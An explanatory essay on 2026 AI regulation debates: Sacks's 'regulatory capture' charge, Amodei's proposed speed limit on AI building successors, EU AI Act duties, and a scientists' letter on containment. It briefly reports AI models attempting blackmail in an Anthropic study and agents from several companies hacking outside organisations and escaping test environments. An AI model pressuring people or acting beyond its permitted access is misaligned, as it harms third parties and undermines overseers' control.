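David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, thinks safety is the developers' responsibility. In September 2026, in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said that fear of AI harming people was "becoming a panic". If he is right, strict rules would delay useful products to prevent harms that may never happen. Huang's complaint that Hinton's estimates have no scientific basis supports the same conclusion. The Canadian government has also been wary of heavy rules, and its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June 2025 that regulation should be "light, tight" and "right".

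Bengio and colleagues had proposed a partial answer to the worry about speculative harms. They wanted strict requirements to take effect automatically when AI reached certain levels of capability, and to relax if progress slowed. Someone who doubts that AI will become dangerous should expect such rules to impose little burden. But the levels are hard to choose and to measure reliably. If they are set too low, the rules would burden harmless systems, and if they are set too high, the rules might take effect too late.

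Another objection is that regulation may protect the companies it is supposed to restrain. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. The most novel part, according to the newsletter article *AI* (Parekh, 2026), is a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that build their successors. Amodei suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself.

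Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that Anthropic was trying to shape the rules for its own benefit. The worry is reasonable because large companies can absorb fixed costs more easily. If audits and paperwork cost $90 million, they would take 1% of a $9 billion budget but 30% of a $300 million budget. Rules limited to the few most powerful systems, as the 2023 paper proposed, would spare most small companies, but not one trying to catch up with the leaders.

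The speed limit is harder to explain as an attempt to hold back rivals. A company whose models are best at building their successors has the most to lose from waiting, and Anthropic could be that company. Requirements for audits and outside testing would probably favour large firms more. A proportional rule, such as one third of the budget, would at least take the same share from every company.

Some people who want regulation share Sacks's suspicion of the companies. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, argues that Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Suspicion of Amodei's motives is a weak argument against regulation, though it is a good reason to have someone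 else write the rules.

Companies can point to real safety work of their own. Anthropic, for example, published the study in which its own models attempted blackmail, and its internal speed limit may slow it down. Anthropic argues that it should keep building more powerful AI because China might otherwise get there first. Hinton told Kennedy it was good that Anthropic warned of the dangers, but he was not convinced by this argument. The same competition could also give Anthropic a reason to weaken its voluntary limits, which is why Hinton wants governments to impose limits on everyone.

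### What governments require now

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is fairly close to the compulsory safety experiments that Hinton wanted. It puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, these developers must test their models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to regulators, and keep the models secure. The duties took effect in August 2025. The maximum fine for breaking them is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

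The Act does not set a minimum level of safety spending or require developers of these models to get a regulator's approval before release. It includes the experiments Hinton asked for in 2024, but not the approval system he favoured in 2026. How much the experiments achieve will depend on how demanding the regulators are, because a company could meet a general duty to test its models with a week's work or a year's.

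Hinton also said at Collision that European AI law explicitly exempts military applications, and he was right. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes systems used or supplied "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", though the Act can still apply when a company sells the same system for civilian use. Hinton took such clauses as a sign that defence departments will not let governments rule out lethal autonomous weapons. The exemption is consistent with that, but it would probably exist anyway, because the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states.

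The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety in September 2026, and Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. A later Reuters report, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), says the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so companies may have to choose auditors before they know exactly what the standards are. The audits could produce the first reliable figures on safety spending, but only if someone asks the auditors to examine spending.

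### The scientists' letter on containment

In an open letter on 13 October 2026, Hinton and about 400 scientists from 34 countries argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. The letter followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and disclosures of several similar incidents. According to The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026), Anthropic said its models had hacked three organisations during testing, Meta said one of its models had hacked another company, and Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test of its cybersecurity abilities.

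The scientists wanted developers to keep models capable of cyberattacks isolated at first, including by disconnecting them from the internet. They also called for independent oversight and an international body to set common standards for containment. Nichols (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that companies would have to tell this body about every security incident in which containment failed, and that the reports would eventually become public.

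These demands are easier to enforce than a spending target. An inspector can check whether a test computer has an internet connection without deciding which employees do safety research. However, developers cannot fully test how an agent behaves on the internet without giving it some access, and they can learn little from an isolated test about what will happen after release.

Yann LeCun did not sign the letter. Reuters reports that he thinks the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks. But if he is right about the cause, better engineering standards for containment would be a sensible response, and most of the letter's demands do not depend on Hinton's fear of a takeover.

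Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said a few days before the letter that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. The Act may not cover every incident of this kind, because Article 2(8) generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so regulators might argue that it ends once a model escapes from its test environment and attacks a real company. The Act also does not create the public register that the scientists want.

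Solomon has discussed an international "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts. Nichols describes a body that would regulate the testing and release of models and have a system for reporting incidents, which would cover much of what the scientists asked for. As of October 2026 it was still an idea, and it would need US support to have much authority over the companies whose models caused the incidents.
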